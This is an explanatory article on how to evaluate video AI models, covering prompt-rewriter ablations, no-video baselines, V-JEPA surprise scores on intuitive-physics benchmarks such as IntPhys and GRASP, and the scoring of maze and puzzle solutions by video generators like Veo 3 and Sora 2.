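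To claim that a video network learned to plan routes from watching video, an evaluator has to rule out the possibility that the language model that rewrites the prompt solved the maze by searching in text. This check isn't needed if the claim is only that the product can solve mazes, because a text search is a legitimate way to do that. The distinction matters in practice because someone might reuse the video network in a robot without the rewriter.

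A video model and a language model working from a text copy of the maze should fail on different mazes. A maze is harder to copy into rows and columns when its corridors curve and vary in width, so an evaluator could compare curved mazes with square ones that have the same junctions and dead ends. If a system does much worse on the curved versions, it may be relying on a text grid. The video network might also find curves harder to draw, so the evaluator should first check that the system can move a circle along a curved corridor without branches.

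### Baselines that withhold the video

A multimodal language model can also answer questions about a clip correctly from language alone. For example, someone who hasn't seen the clip could probably guess the answer to "What does the man do after picking up the kettle?" The same problem affects a latent predictor connected to a language model. A *no-video baseline* measures how often the system answers correctly without the clip.

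*Video-Oasis* (Lim, Shim and colleagues, 2026) audited existing benchmarks for video understanding and found that models could solve 54% of the samples without visual input or without temporal context (55% in a later version of the paper). That figure includes questions that need a picture but not the order of events, such as what color a car is, so the share that models could solve without any visual input is smaller.

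On the remaining samples, leading models did barely better than random guessing. Some of that drop is expected, because removing the questions that models can answer by other means leaves a harder set. But the result still shows that a high score on the original benchmarks is weak evidence that a model can follow events over time.

An evaluator can learn more by comparing answers to each question with and without the video. *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) replaces the video with a black screen and sorts questions into four groups: right only with the video, right both times, right only with the black screen, and wrong both times. Only the first group suggests that the model used the video. A model that scores 60% with the video and 55% without it may be using the video less than one that scores 50% with it and 25% without it.

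On about 100 temporal reasoning questions, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scored two to six percentage points lower with the video than with the black screen. A difference that small could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the video helped.

Further baselines can show what kind of visual information a model needs. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) uses blank frames, one repeated frame, shuffled frames and reversed frames. It counts a question as dependent on motion if a model gets it right with the full video but wrong with a single frame. It also varies the position codes, which give the network each frame's place in the sequence. This is sensible because shuffled frames that keep their original codes might still reveal the correct order.

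*TempCore* (2025) measures whether a model's performance depends on which frames it sees. Choosing the right frames clearly helped on 5.6% of the samples in MVBench, which has short clips, and on 29.7% in Video-MME, which has longer ones. *TempCore* points out that the other questions are still useful for testing whether models recognize objects and scenes, but they shouldn't count toward a score for temporal reasoning.

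The equivalent test for a video generator keeps the prompt but replaces the maze with a blank picture with only the red and green circles. The evaluator can then lay the circle's path over the original maze. If it fits the correct route much more often than paths from unrelated clips do, the prompt must have contained information about the route.

### The order in which to remove components

It makes sense to run the tests that work on any commercial service before those that need access to the model. All the tests should use the same mazes and, where possible, the same random seeds.

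| Test | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the maze with a blank picture | The prompt reveals the route, or the mazes are easy to guess | The system needs the picture |
| 2. Give the maze to a strong language model alone | A rewriter could have found the route | A rewriter is a less likely explanation, if the model had enough attempts and reasoning |
| 3. Keep the rewritten prompt but delete any directions | The rest of the system can find the route | The rewriter probably supplied the route |
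| 4. Turn the rewriter off | The system does not need the rewriter | The system needs either the route or the clearer wording |
| 5. Use the same text encoding for every maze | The video network found the route from the picture | The text encoder may have supplied information about the maze |

The third test requires access to the rewritten prompt and a way to submit the edited version without another rewrite. The evaluator can then also swap prompts between two mazes that have the same start and goal but different routes. If the circle follows the route from the other maze and goes through walls, the video network is following the text. If the circle takes the correct route despite the wrong directions, that is good evidence that the network can plan from the picture.

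The fifth test requires an open-weight model. The evaluator encodes one general instruction without showing the encoder any maze, then reuses that encoding for every maze, so no language model has any information about the particular maze being solved. A failure means little unless the model still passes the single-corridor check with the same encoding.

Some services hide the rewritten prompt and do not let users turn the rewriter off. An evaluator can still run the first two tests on these services. If a current language model can solve the mazes on its own, the evaluator should credit any success to the system as a whole and leave open whether the video network can plan a route.

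## Testing predictive models by their surprise at impossible events

A latent predictor takes no text instructions and generates no images, so an evaluator cannot ask it where a hidden ball has gone. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with infants, and many use *violation of expectation* to get around it. A researcher shows an infant two similar events, one possible and one impossible, and measures the reaction to each, usually by timing how long the infant looks. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) describes a version in which a board hides a glass of water and then moves toward it. Many six-month-olds react with surprise if the board keeps going as if the glass weren't there. The experiment with dogs, which looked longer when an animated ball vanished behind a pole, used the same method.

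Infants can look longer at an event for reasons other than surprise. Researchers therefore make the two events as similar as they can and often begin with trials that let the infant get used to the scene.

With a latent predictor, prediction error replaces looking time. The *surprise score* is the distance between the model's prediction and what the video then shows. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If the model has learned that objects continue to exist out of sight, its score for this clip should be higher than for a matched clip in which the ball reappears.

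### How to calculate a surprise score

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score as:

S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

Here x is the video. The function f_C selects and encodes the frames that the model may use as context. The predictor p uses that encoding, along with the action a if the model accepts one, to predict the encoding of the frames that follow. V-JEPA does not accept an action, so it omits a. The function f_T selects and encodes the frames that actually followed, and d is the distance between the predicted and actual encodings. For V-JEPA, d is the average absolute difference between their corresponding values.

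A clip is usually longer than the model's input, so the evaluator slides a window along it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used this procedure for V-JEPA:

1. Take a window of frames, typically 16 frames covering two or three seconds, and encode the first few.
2. Use the predictor to estimate the encoding of the remaining frames.
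3. Encode the frames that actually appeared, and measure the distance between the two encodings.
4. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the clip.
5. Average the results, do the same for the matched clip, and label the clip with the higher average as impossible.

A model that guesses will be right about half of the time.

The clips have to match because an impossible event changes the score only slightly. In one set of clips about object permanence, the average score was about 0.57 for impossible clips and 0.56 for possible ones. The possible clips' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.016, twice the average difference within a pair. A possible clip of a complicated scene can therefore easily score higher than an impossible clip of a simple one. Garrido and colleagues found that the highest score in a clip works better than the average for judging a clip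 without a matched partner, because the average depends more on how complicated the scene is.

Ordinary events can also cause a high surprise score. For instance, an object that enters the picture from the side is hard to predict, although nothing impossible has happened. The score measures how badly the model predicted the video, so an evaluator needs further evidence to conclude that a violation of physics caused the high score.

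### V-JEPA's scores and the untrained baseline

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks. IntPhys and GRASP use simulated scenes, and InfLevel uses real footage. V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Its developers had built it for tasks such as recognizing actions, and they had not trained it to tell possible from impossible events. Garrido and colleagues also say that the benchmarks played no part in V-JEPA's development, so this is a good candidate for an unanticipated ability. (The same does not hold for later models in the line, since Meta now tests for it.)

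Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks with the same design but random weights. If such a network scores well above the 50% expected from guessing, the clips probably contain a cue that has nothing to do with physics. The table compares 20 untrained networks with five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA model on every property where training made a statistically significant difference.

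| Benchmark | Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Continuity (objects do not jump from place to place) | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support (objects fall when nothing holds them up) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
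| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Untrained networks did noticeably better than chance on GRASP. GRASP was designed for judging single clips, so the clips in a pair match less closely than those in IntPhys. A score of 62% for inertia is therefore an improvement of about eight percentage points over untrained networks, rather than the twelve that a comparison with chance would give.

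Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain for color constancy, solidity or collision on GRASP, or for gravity or solidity on InfLevel. The two InfLevel results are weak evidence about what V-JEPA has learned, because those tests are impossible without an earlier clip that shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA's input is too short to include it. The GRASP failures on solidity and collision are more informative. They suggest that V-JEPA is worse at predicting how objects affect one another than at predicting that an object will persist. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or too fast for the model's frame rate.

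These are all best-case scores, because Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths for every model and reported the highest score for each property. They argue that the aim was to find out whether a model has the necessary information at all. GRASP and InfLevel also lack separate clips for tuning. With one context length for everything, V-JEPA's scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance. A private test set further supports the IntPhys result, with V-JEPA doing at least as well as paid human participants on every property.

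Both V-JEPA and the humans made more errors when the impossible event happened behind a screen. This is weak evidence that they use a similar process, since a hidden event gives any observer less information.

A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of unique video, mostly tutorials, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without the inborn core knowledge that some psychologists attribute to infants. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that he found the demonstration compelling. But the conclusion holds only if the surprise score measures a grasp of physics, and later experiments give reasons to doubt that it does.

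### More realistic scenes

Four months later, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, which several of V-JEPA's developers helped to create. Each scene comes in four versions. In one example, a ball rolls along a path that may or may not have a brick on it.

| | Ball changes course | Ball continues straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Possible | Impossible |
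| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

A model that always gives a higher surprise score when the ball changes course will be right when there is no brick and wrong when there is one, so it will score 50%. To do better, it has to use both the ball's movement and whether a brick is present.

The new version of IntPhys differs from the original mainly in its realistic scenery and lighting, cameras that sometimes move, and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Both versions have the same four-part structure, so the structure does not explain why the new one is harder. Models that had done well on the original did badly on the new version.

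| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Humans | not listed | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is the best result from about a dozen runs with different settings. The main set has 506 pairs, so the 95% interval for a single run with that score would be about 53% to 62%. The held-out score comes from one run with settings chosen beforehand, but the held-out set has only 172 pairs, so its 95% interval of about 49% to 64% includes chance.

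The comparison with humans, if anything, favors the models, which only had to choose between two matched clips. Human participants rated one clip at a time without seeing its partner, and Bordes and colleagues took the majority view of three people.

Quentin Garrido told Quanta Magazine that one possible explanation for the poor results is that V-JEPA 2 can take in only a few seconds of video. If an object disappears before the context frames start, the model has no information about it and cannot predict its return. The low score therefore may not mean that V-JEPA 2 lacks object permanence. An evaluator could test this explanation by rendering the same scenes with the objects out of sight for less time. If memory is the problem, V-JEPA 2 should do much better. If it still fails, the cause is more likely the scenery, the camera movement or the physics.

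Scores on the older benchmarks also vary in ways that are hard to explain by a single underlying ability. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) list Cosmos-4B at 99.5% on IntPhys, 14 points higher than in the table above, and at 44.8% on InfLevel. They also trained V-JEPA 2 models of three sizes on the same videos. The middle size scored highest of the three on IntPhys, at 96.9%, and lowest on GRASP, at 53.0%, so the choice of benchmark would change which model appeared to understand physics best.

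### Video from children's head cameras

Infants learn about objects from everyday scenes at home rather than from millions of internet clips, so the kind of video might matter more than the amount. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing.

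The comparison models did little better. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of video scored 54%, despite its good results on the original IntPhys. Because every model was close to chance, the experiment cannot show whether a child's view of the world is better or worse training material than internet video. Comparing the two would require an easier benchmark, on which some models succeed.

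Su and colleagues also plotted the surprise scores over time. The curves for a possible clip and its impossible partner were nearly the same, even in a pair that all the V-JEPA models had classified correctly, so a small random difference can determine which clip has the higher average surprise. They think models may need to learn from actions as well as images, as a child does by reaching for things and moving around. They note that their videos cover only a small part of what the children saw.

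### Flipping and reversing clips

A high surprise score can be due to unusual movement rather than broken physics. An object that jumps across the screen violates continuity, but it also moves in a way that almost never occurs in natural video, so a model that had learned only which movements are common would also predict the jump badly.

In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by transforming whole clips. A clip flipped from left to right is still physically possible. Turning it upside down makes falling objects rise, and playing it backward can make a ball that rolled to a stop start moving by itself. According to Hu and colleagues, all three changes preserve the basic statistics of the movement. A model that understands gravity and momentum should therefore have higher surprise scores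 for upside-down and reversed clips, but not for clips flipped from left to right.

V-JEPA did that on GRASP. On IntPhys it did the opposite, and its surprise scores rose for clips flipped from left to right but not for upside-down or reversed ones.

Unfamiliarity does not easily explain the IntPhys result, because V-JEPA should have been used to left-right flips. The training procedure that Garrido and colleagues describe applies them at random. The lack of a reaction to reversed clips is less of a problem, at least for some scenes. A ball rolling at a steady speed looks just as possible in reverse, so a good model should not react to the reversal.

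V-JEPA's high score on GRASP might also reflect the unfamiliar look of upside-down rooms rather than the violation of gravity, since such rooms are rare in ordinary video and the model's training did not include upside-down flips. Reversing a clip is a cleaner test because it changes only the order of the frames. Hu and colleagues presented their study as a conference poster, and the abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size. Even so, because the results on the two benchmarks conflict, neither supports a general claim about V-JEPA's understanding of physics.

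*Temporal Reversal Asymmetry*, another study of reversed clips, is more favorable. It compares V-JEPA 2's errors on forward and reversed versions of 380 physics simulations. Some simulated objects lose energy as they move or bounce, which makes the reversed clip look wrong. The difference in error was close to zero when the motion was reversible and largest when objects lost energy gradually throughout the clip. It was smaller when they stopped almost immediately, leaving little to see. These results are consistent with a model that has learned how moving things slow down. But V-JEPA 2 could have learned this as a common visual pattern, without learning anything that would help it predict a collision or a hidden object.

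### Stopping and falling, with and without a platform

Hristov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of a mismatch between surprise scores and physics. They used a *crossed design*, testing every combination of two factors, how a ball moved and what was underneath it, so that they could separate the effects of each.

Each clip showed a ball falling toward a small platform, which was either solid or had a gap in the middle. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Hristov and colleagues made 256 versions with different ball sizes, positions, colors and camera angles. V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted the next three seconds. The ball reached the platform about a fifth of a second into the predicted part, so the model had to predict what would happen there.

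| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher average surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Stopping |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible | Stopping |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher for stopping in both settings, even though stopping is the only possible outcome on a solid platform. If Hristov and colleagues had used only the gap, the model would have appeared to do well, because a randomly chosen impossible clip had a higher error than a randomly chosen possible one about 88% of the time. With the solid platform, the figure was about 8%.

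A model could have a general bias against stopping and still take some account of the platform. To check for this, one can compare the effect of falling in the two settings:

I = [S(fall, platform) − S(stop, platform)] − [S(fall, gap) − S(stop, gap)]

The difference I will be positive if the platform makes falling more surprising, whatever the model's general bias. The averages that Hristov and colleagues report give −0.0067 for the first bracket and −0.0069 for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0007, so I is about 0.0002. When the colors of the whole clip were shifted, I was about −0.0003. These results show no sign that the platform affected the surprise score.

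A simple explanation is that the predictor extended the ball's downward movement and ignored what lay beneath it. Its surprise would then be high whenever the ball stopped. The experiment resembles a stricter version of the inverted trap-tube, because a model that ignores the change in the apparatus must be wrong in one of the two settings.

Another possibility is that V-JEPA 2 did not detect the gap, which would make the failure one of perception. The platform was small, and the experiment did not check whether the model's encoding distinguished a solid platform from a split one. The two settings also differed in shadows and in how much of the ball was visible, and all the clips came from one family of simple simulated scenes. The result is strong evidence that this surprise score did not track physics in these scenes, but weaker evidence about how V-JEPA 2 would respond to real objects.

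Hristov and colleagues also tried to use the score to flag impossible clips. They chose the threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips in 24 other versions of the scene, then applied it unchanged to the 256 test versions. The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the solid platform. It also missed about 23% of the impossible clips.

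If 1% of clips contained an impossible event, only about 1.1% of the clips that such an alarm flagged would contain one, so the alarm would be nearly useless. This matters because some researchers use prediction errors to choose the most physically plausible of several generated videos, or as a reward in training.

### Still pictures, colors and wrong actions

If surprise scores measured only violations of physics, a clip in which nothing happens should score low. Hristov and colleagues divided clips of colliding and falling objects from the Physion++ benchmark into windows of 16 frames, then replaced each window with copies of a single frame. In an average video, the still version scored at least as high as the original for about 84% of windows. Shifting the colors of a whole window, which also doesn't change the physics, slightly lowered the error.

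These results come from a smaller V-JEPA 2 model and a different scoring method, in which the encoder processes the whole window before the predictor starts, so information from later frames can leak into the prediction. The results show that this version of the score responds to things other than physics, but not how often it would miss an impossible event, because Physion++ contains none.

An evaluator can also change the action when testing an action-conditioned world model. *LeWorldModel* (2026) introduced such a model, along with a violation-of-expectation test. The surprise score was consistently higher when an object suddenly jumped to a random place than in the unaltered video. This is encouraging, but the jump is also a large visual change, which could itself raise the score.

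Hristov and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and two similar systems, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. They kept the video the same but gave the models the opposite of the action the agent had taken. The prediction error rose in all three models, so their predictions depend on the action. But changing the colors in the final frame raised the error more. In one comparison, where the two changes altered the picture by similar amounts, the color change raised the error about 16 times as much as the wrong action did for DINO-WM and about six times as much for JEPA-WM.

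A sudden color change is arguably a violation of physics too, because objects do not normally change color by themselves. Hristov and colleagues therefore also recolored objects for the whole clip. LeWorldModel's error was still higher on average for a block in the agent's usual blue than for one in an equally different orange. The gap was much smaller than with a sudden change, but it shows that the score depends partly on which colors are present.

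Color can carry useful information in this task because it identifies the agent and the block, so a model that reacts to color is not necessarily making a mistake. However, attributing a high error to physics requires first ruling out color as the cause.

### What a low score can hide

A model can contain physical information that its surprise score does not reflect. One way to look for it is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations. Hristov and colleagues trained probes to tell possible from impossible clips in IntPhys 2 and tested them on scenes not used to train them. Probes on V-JEPA 2's encodings were right about 58% of the time (95% interval 54% to 62%). Probes on VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored 49%, and probes on basic image statistics such as color and brightness scored 50%.

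The advantage is small, and without the recolored and darkened versions of the clips, V-JEPA 2's result fell to 55% and its lead over the image statistics could have been due to chance. But other researchers have found similar signs. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2, both for V-JEPA 2 and for diffusion-based video generators. On a stricter measure, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists scores for V-JEPA 2 from 41% to 78%, depending on the type of probe.

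A probe can find information that the predictor does not use, so the probe results and the crossed experiment are compatible. Hristov and colleagues looked for a connection between the two by measuring how far different changes move a clip's encoding. Changing the colors moved it by about 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos in the first layer they measured, but by only 8% in the last. When they used such distances to predict how the surprise scores would change in the platform experiment, the predictions were hardly better than those based on visible features and the experimental conditions alone. The small shift in the last layer therefore may not mean that color has little influence on the surprise score.

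Averaging can also hide a real increase in error. V-JEPA divides each picture into 196 patches (14 by 14). If a ball covers four of them and the error there doubles, the average error rises by only about 2%, which is similar to the differences between possible and impossible clips in IntPhys. A few leaves moving in the background could have a larger effect. IntPhys 2 includes a small set of scenes for checking this, with each clip rendered three times with slight differences in details such as clouds or wind. If the surprise score varies more between these copies than between the possible and impossible versions, it is mostly measuring noise.

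An evaluator could reduce the problem by scoring only the patches where the object is or should be. The evaluator would have to score the same patches in both clips of a pair, because otherwise the choice of patches could reveal which clip is impossible.

V-JEPA also makes a single prediction without estimating the prediction's uncertainty. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Quanta Magazine that this is an important omission. A falling leaf might land in many places, so even a good model's prediction will often be far off. But a ball resting on a table should stay where it is, so a much smaller error would suggest that something odd had happened.

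A model that predicted a range of outcomes could take this into account. Suppose it predicts that a quantity y will follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A standard measure of surprise is then the negative logarithm of the probability density:

−ln p(y) = (y − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ + constant

Without the constant, an error of 2 gives a surprise of about 1.2 if the model was uncertain (σ = 2) and about 7.3 if it was confident (σ = 0.5). V-JEPA's score would be the same in both cases.

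Some newer models do predict probabilities. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents the changes in a short clip as a sequence of 256 symbols and predicts the probability of each symbol in turn. An evaluator can multiply these probabilities to compare how likely two matched clips are under the model. However, the part of PhiZero that predicts the symbols began as a multimodal language model, so if it passed this test, its knowledge of physics could have come from text rather than video.

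### Replies and results for newer models

V-JEPA's developers do not seem to have replied publicly to the flip experiment or the platform experiment. They acknowledge some of the same limits in their own work, including short memory and weak results on interactions between objects. Several of them have since worked on locating physical information inside the network, as in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026).

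Newer versions show little sign so far of having solved the problem. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained V-JEPA 2.1 further on videos of driving, robots and human movement, and also trained it to estimate physical measurements such as speed and joint angles. On 2,048 pairs from GRASP, the resulting model picked out the impossible clip 57.8% of the time. A control model trained on the same extra video but without the measurements scored 2.2 percentage points lower.

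Both scores are below the 66% that Garrido and colleagues reported for the original V-JEPA. It is unclear whether V-JEPA 2.1 is worse at this test, because the studies averaged their results differently and Garrido and colleagues chose the best context length for each property. The gain from the measurements is also uncertain, because each version of the model was trained only once.

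## Testing reasoning in generated videos

A video generator shows its answer in the frames it makes, so an evaluator can check the answer itself instead of relying on a surprise score. Deciding what counts as correct is difficult, however. Deng (2025) reported in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* that OpenAI's Sora 2 solved 87% of mazes. Tong, Mou and colleagues reported 13% on another set. On a third set, Liu and colleagues found that Sora 2 reached the goal 75% of the time but followed the best route only 1% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the difficulty of the mazes (Deng's had only 3×3 cells), but the scoring criterion also matters, since the 75% and the 1% come from the same test.

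### From a clip to a scored answer

To score a maze, an evaluator can write a program that recovers the circle's path and checks it against the original picture:

1. Find the circle in every frame and record its position. Flag any clip in which it disappears or splits in two.
2. Join each position to the next with a straight line, and check whether the line crosses a wall. Checking the positions alone would miss a circle that jumps over a thin wall between two frames.
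3. Compare the walls and the goal in each frame with the starting image, so that a clip fails if a wall vanishes or the goal moves.
4. Check that the circle reaches the goal.

Wiedemer and colleagues scored Veo 3 in much the same way. Their program accepted any legal route but rejected a video if the circle jumped over a wall or clipped a boundary, or if the goal changed position.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the best route the object completed before its first mistake:

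(1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ⁿ Πₖ₌₁ʲ 1[v̂ₖ = vₖ]

Here n is the number of steps in the best route, vₖ is the correct kth step, and v̂ₖ is the kth step in the clip. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so the product drops to zero at the first mistake and stays there. An object that first goes wrong on step 6 of 20 scores 5/20, or 25%, even if it reaches the goal later.

The table shows how much results on regular mazes depend on the measure used. Wan-R1 is the model Liu and colleagues trained to solve mazes.

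| Model | Reached the goal | Share of route before first mistake | Exactly the best route | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0% | 45.1% | 1.4% | 303% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro | 75.0% | 12.8% | 0% | 162% |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2% | 24.6% | 0% | 141% |
| Wan-R1 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 61.1% | 5% |

Sora 2 reached the goal about as often as a model trained on mazes, but its paths were about four times as long as the best route. This suggests that it often wandered until it found the goal, though small errors in tracking the object could also have added some distance. Counting only arrivals could therefore overstate its ability. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because a model that takes one wrong turn and corrects it has still solved the maze. Wiedemer and colleagues counted any legal route to the goal, which is a better test of whether a model can solve mazes than either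 extreme.

### Comparing the score with a simple program

A model can also reach the end of a maze using only legal moves without planning. To find out how often this would happen, an evaluator can write a *scripted cue-follower*, a short program that follows one simple rule, and run it on the same mazes with the same scoring.

Suppose a program stays in the maze's corridors, never turns back, and picks at random wherever the path splits in two. If the correct route passes three such junctions, the program succeeds on 12.5% of attempts, and at least once in ten attempts 74% of the time. With six junctions, its chance of succeeding within ten attempts falls to 15%. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts (pass@10). Unless the correct routes had more than three junctions, that score alone is not enough to tell whether Veo 3 planned its route or made legal moves and turned at random.

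Veo 2 scored much lower, at 14%, but most of its failures were illegal moves early in the clip, so Veo 3 may have improved mainly at staying in the corridors rather than at finding the route. An evaluator could check this by sorting the mazes by their number of junctions. If the success rate per attempt halves with each additional junction, the model is probably guessing at each one.

Other programs can follow other cues, such as always heading toward the goal or always taking the widest corridor. Comparing their results with the model's, maze by maze, helps show whether the model uses the same cue. If a program that heads toward the goal solves 30 of 50 mazes, a model that solves 28 of those 30 but only two of the other 20 is probably using the same cue, while a model that solves 17 of the 30 and 12 of the other 20 probably isn't.

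Guo and colleagues saw an error of this kind in Veo 3. In one task, the model had to move through a grid in a fixed sequence of steps, but it repeatedly drifted toward a visually prominent cell in the center.

### Veo 3 on symmetry and analogies

Veo 3 is very unlikely to pass the symmetry test by guessing, because the half of the grid it had to fill has 80 cells and a single wrong color fails the clip. Wiedemer and colleagues compared each cell's average color with the correct one and allowed only small differences. Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2 and Nano Banana.

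The number of wrong cells shows how Veo 3 failed. With the best prompt, it averaged 7.0 wrong cells per clip on random patterns. Since 68% of clips had none, the failures must have averaged about 22. A similar prompt that also asked for a static camera had a slightly lower pass rate of 65%, but its failures averaged only about ten wrong cells. Near misses like these are better evidence that the model had grasped the rule but made a drawing error. However, a blank half would also get many cells right if the pattern is sparse, so an evaluator should calculate that baseline before giving credit for a low error count.

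In the analogy test, Veo 3 had to apply the change shown in one object to another. The test had 50 items for each of four changes: color, size, reflection and rotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched each result to the most similar of the three possible answers. Veo 3 could solve the color and size analogies, but scored below chance (33%) on reflection and rotation.

A score below chance indicates that the model made systematic errors. If a clip showed no object, or the wrong type of object, the scoring program picked one of the three answers at random, so useless clips pushed the score toward 33% and can't explain a score below that. Veo 3 tended to reflect or rotate the object about the wrong axis. Veo 2 also scored below chance on these items, but it usually copied the object unchanged. These errors suggest that Veo 3 had identified the type of change and Veo 2 had not.

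An evaluator should first rule out bad luck. On 50 items, a model that guesses will score between about 20% and 46% in 95% of tests. Majority voting provides further evidence, because the most common answer wins more often as votes are added. Veo 3's majority-vote score fell, but it would have stayed near 33% if the model had been guessing evenly.

The judge might also be marking correct answers as wrong because it confuses two kinds of reflection. Gemini's ratings matched the researchers' on more than 88% of a sample, but the sample had only 25 items per type of change. Comparing Veo 3's scores on left-right and up-down items would help. If it always reflects objects from left to right, it should do well on left-right items and very badly on up-down ones.

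### Results from four benchmarks

Four benchmarks cover a wider range of problems. Guo and colleagues released MME-CoF with their study of Veo 3 in October 2025, and *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* followed in February 2026. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) tests image and video models on physical, factual and symbolic problems. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether generators can continue a scene correctly, for example by showing what happens when someone pulls a tablecloth out from under the dishes.

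| Benchmark | Test material | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoF (Guo and colleagues) | 120 items in 12 categories | Veo 3's clips rated good, moderate or bad | Veo 3 handles short, simple tasks but not long or abstract ones |
| *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* | 100 tasks with five items each | Fixed rules, from 0 to 1 | Humans 0.97, Sora 2 0.55, Veo 3.1 0.48, Wan2.2 0.37 |
| ViGoR-Bench (Han and colleagues) | 20 kinds of task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference answers | Correct final frame: Sora 2 Pro 10.1%, Veo 3 8.4%, Kling 1.6 1.6% |
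| WorldReasonBench (Wu and colleagues) | 436 cases, most with five to seven questions | Qwen3.5-27B answers questions about the clip | Out of 100: Seedance 2.0 39.8, Veo 3.1 Fast 35.3, Sora 2 34.3, open models 14.4 to 17.9 |

The scores are not comparable across benchmarks. The February suite gives partial credit, so Sora 2's score of 0.55 does not mean that it solved 55% of the tasks. Several open models scored about 0.27. Interpreting that figure would require knowing the score of a clip that only repeats the starting image, because such a clip might earn some credit for keeping the background intact.

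Guo and colleagues provide the most detail about how Veo 3 fails. The model could find and focus on prominent objects but often missed small ones in cluttered scenes. It handled simple spatial layouts but made mistakes when the viewpoint changed. When it had to fold or assemble three-dimensional shapes, the parts were often misaligned or passed through each other. These errors suggest that perception and drawing, as well as reasoning, limit Veo 3.

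Han and colleagues scored both the process and the final frame of each clip. On the process score for reasoning, which measures how far the changes in a clip move it toward the solution, Sora 2 Pro scored 34.8 out of 100. Its final frame was correct in only 10.1% of cases. Han and colleagues call this an "illusion of reasoning", in which clips look smooth and coherent but don't solve the problem.

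Another part of the explanation may be that the clips continued after the answer appeared. Sora 2 Pro scored 85.5 for visual quality during the process, but only 20% of its final frames passed the visual quality check. Its score for keeping the background intact fell from about 70 to 24.5. Some drop is expected because the process scores are graded and the final ones are pass or fail, but these drops are large, and the measures have little to do with logic. Nano Banana Pro, which outputs a single image and so has no later frames that could spoil the answer, was correct 46.4% of the time.

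Wu and colleagues tried to limit the credit a clip can earn from looking right in still frames. Their main score is:

A⁰·⁸ × D⁰·²

A is the share of all questions answered correctly, and D is the average accuracy on questions about the order of events and their causes. The correction is mild. The open model LongCat-Video answered 19.7% of all questions correctly, and although its D was only 54% of its A, its final score fell only to 17.4. About half of the questions concern visible facts and details, and a frozen starting image might be enough to get some of these right. The ratio of D to A is therefore useful alongside the main score. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.91 for commercial models and from 0.54 to 0.63 for open ones.

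Wu and colleagues also ran some models with prompts that explained what should happen, to separate working out the outcome from drawing it. With these prompts, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 45.4%, so part of its difficulty was in predicting the outcome. It still failed more than half of the questions, and those failures must have other causes, such as poor drawing, failure to follow the prompt or mistakes by the judge.

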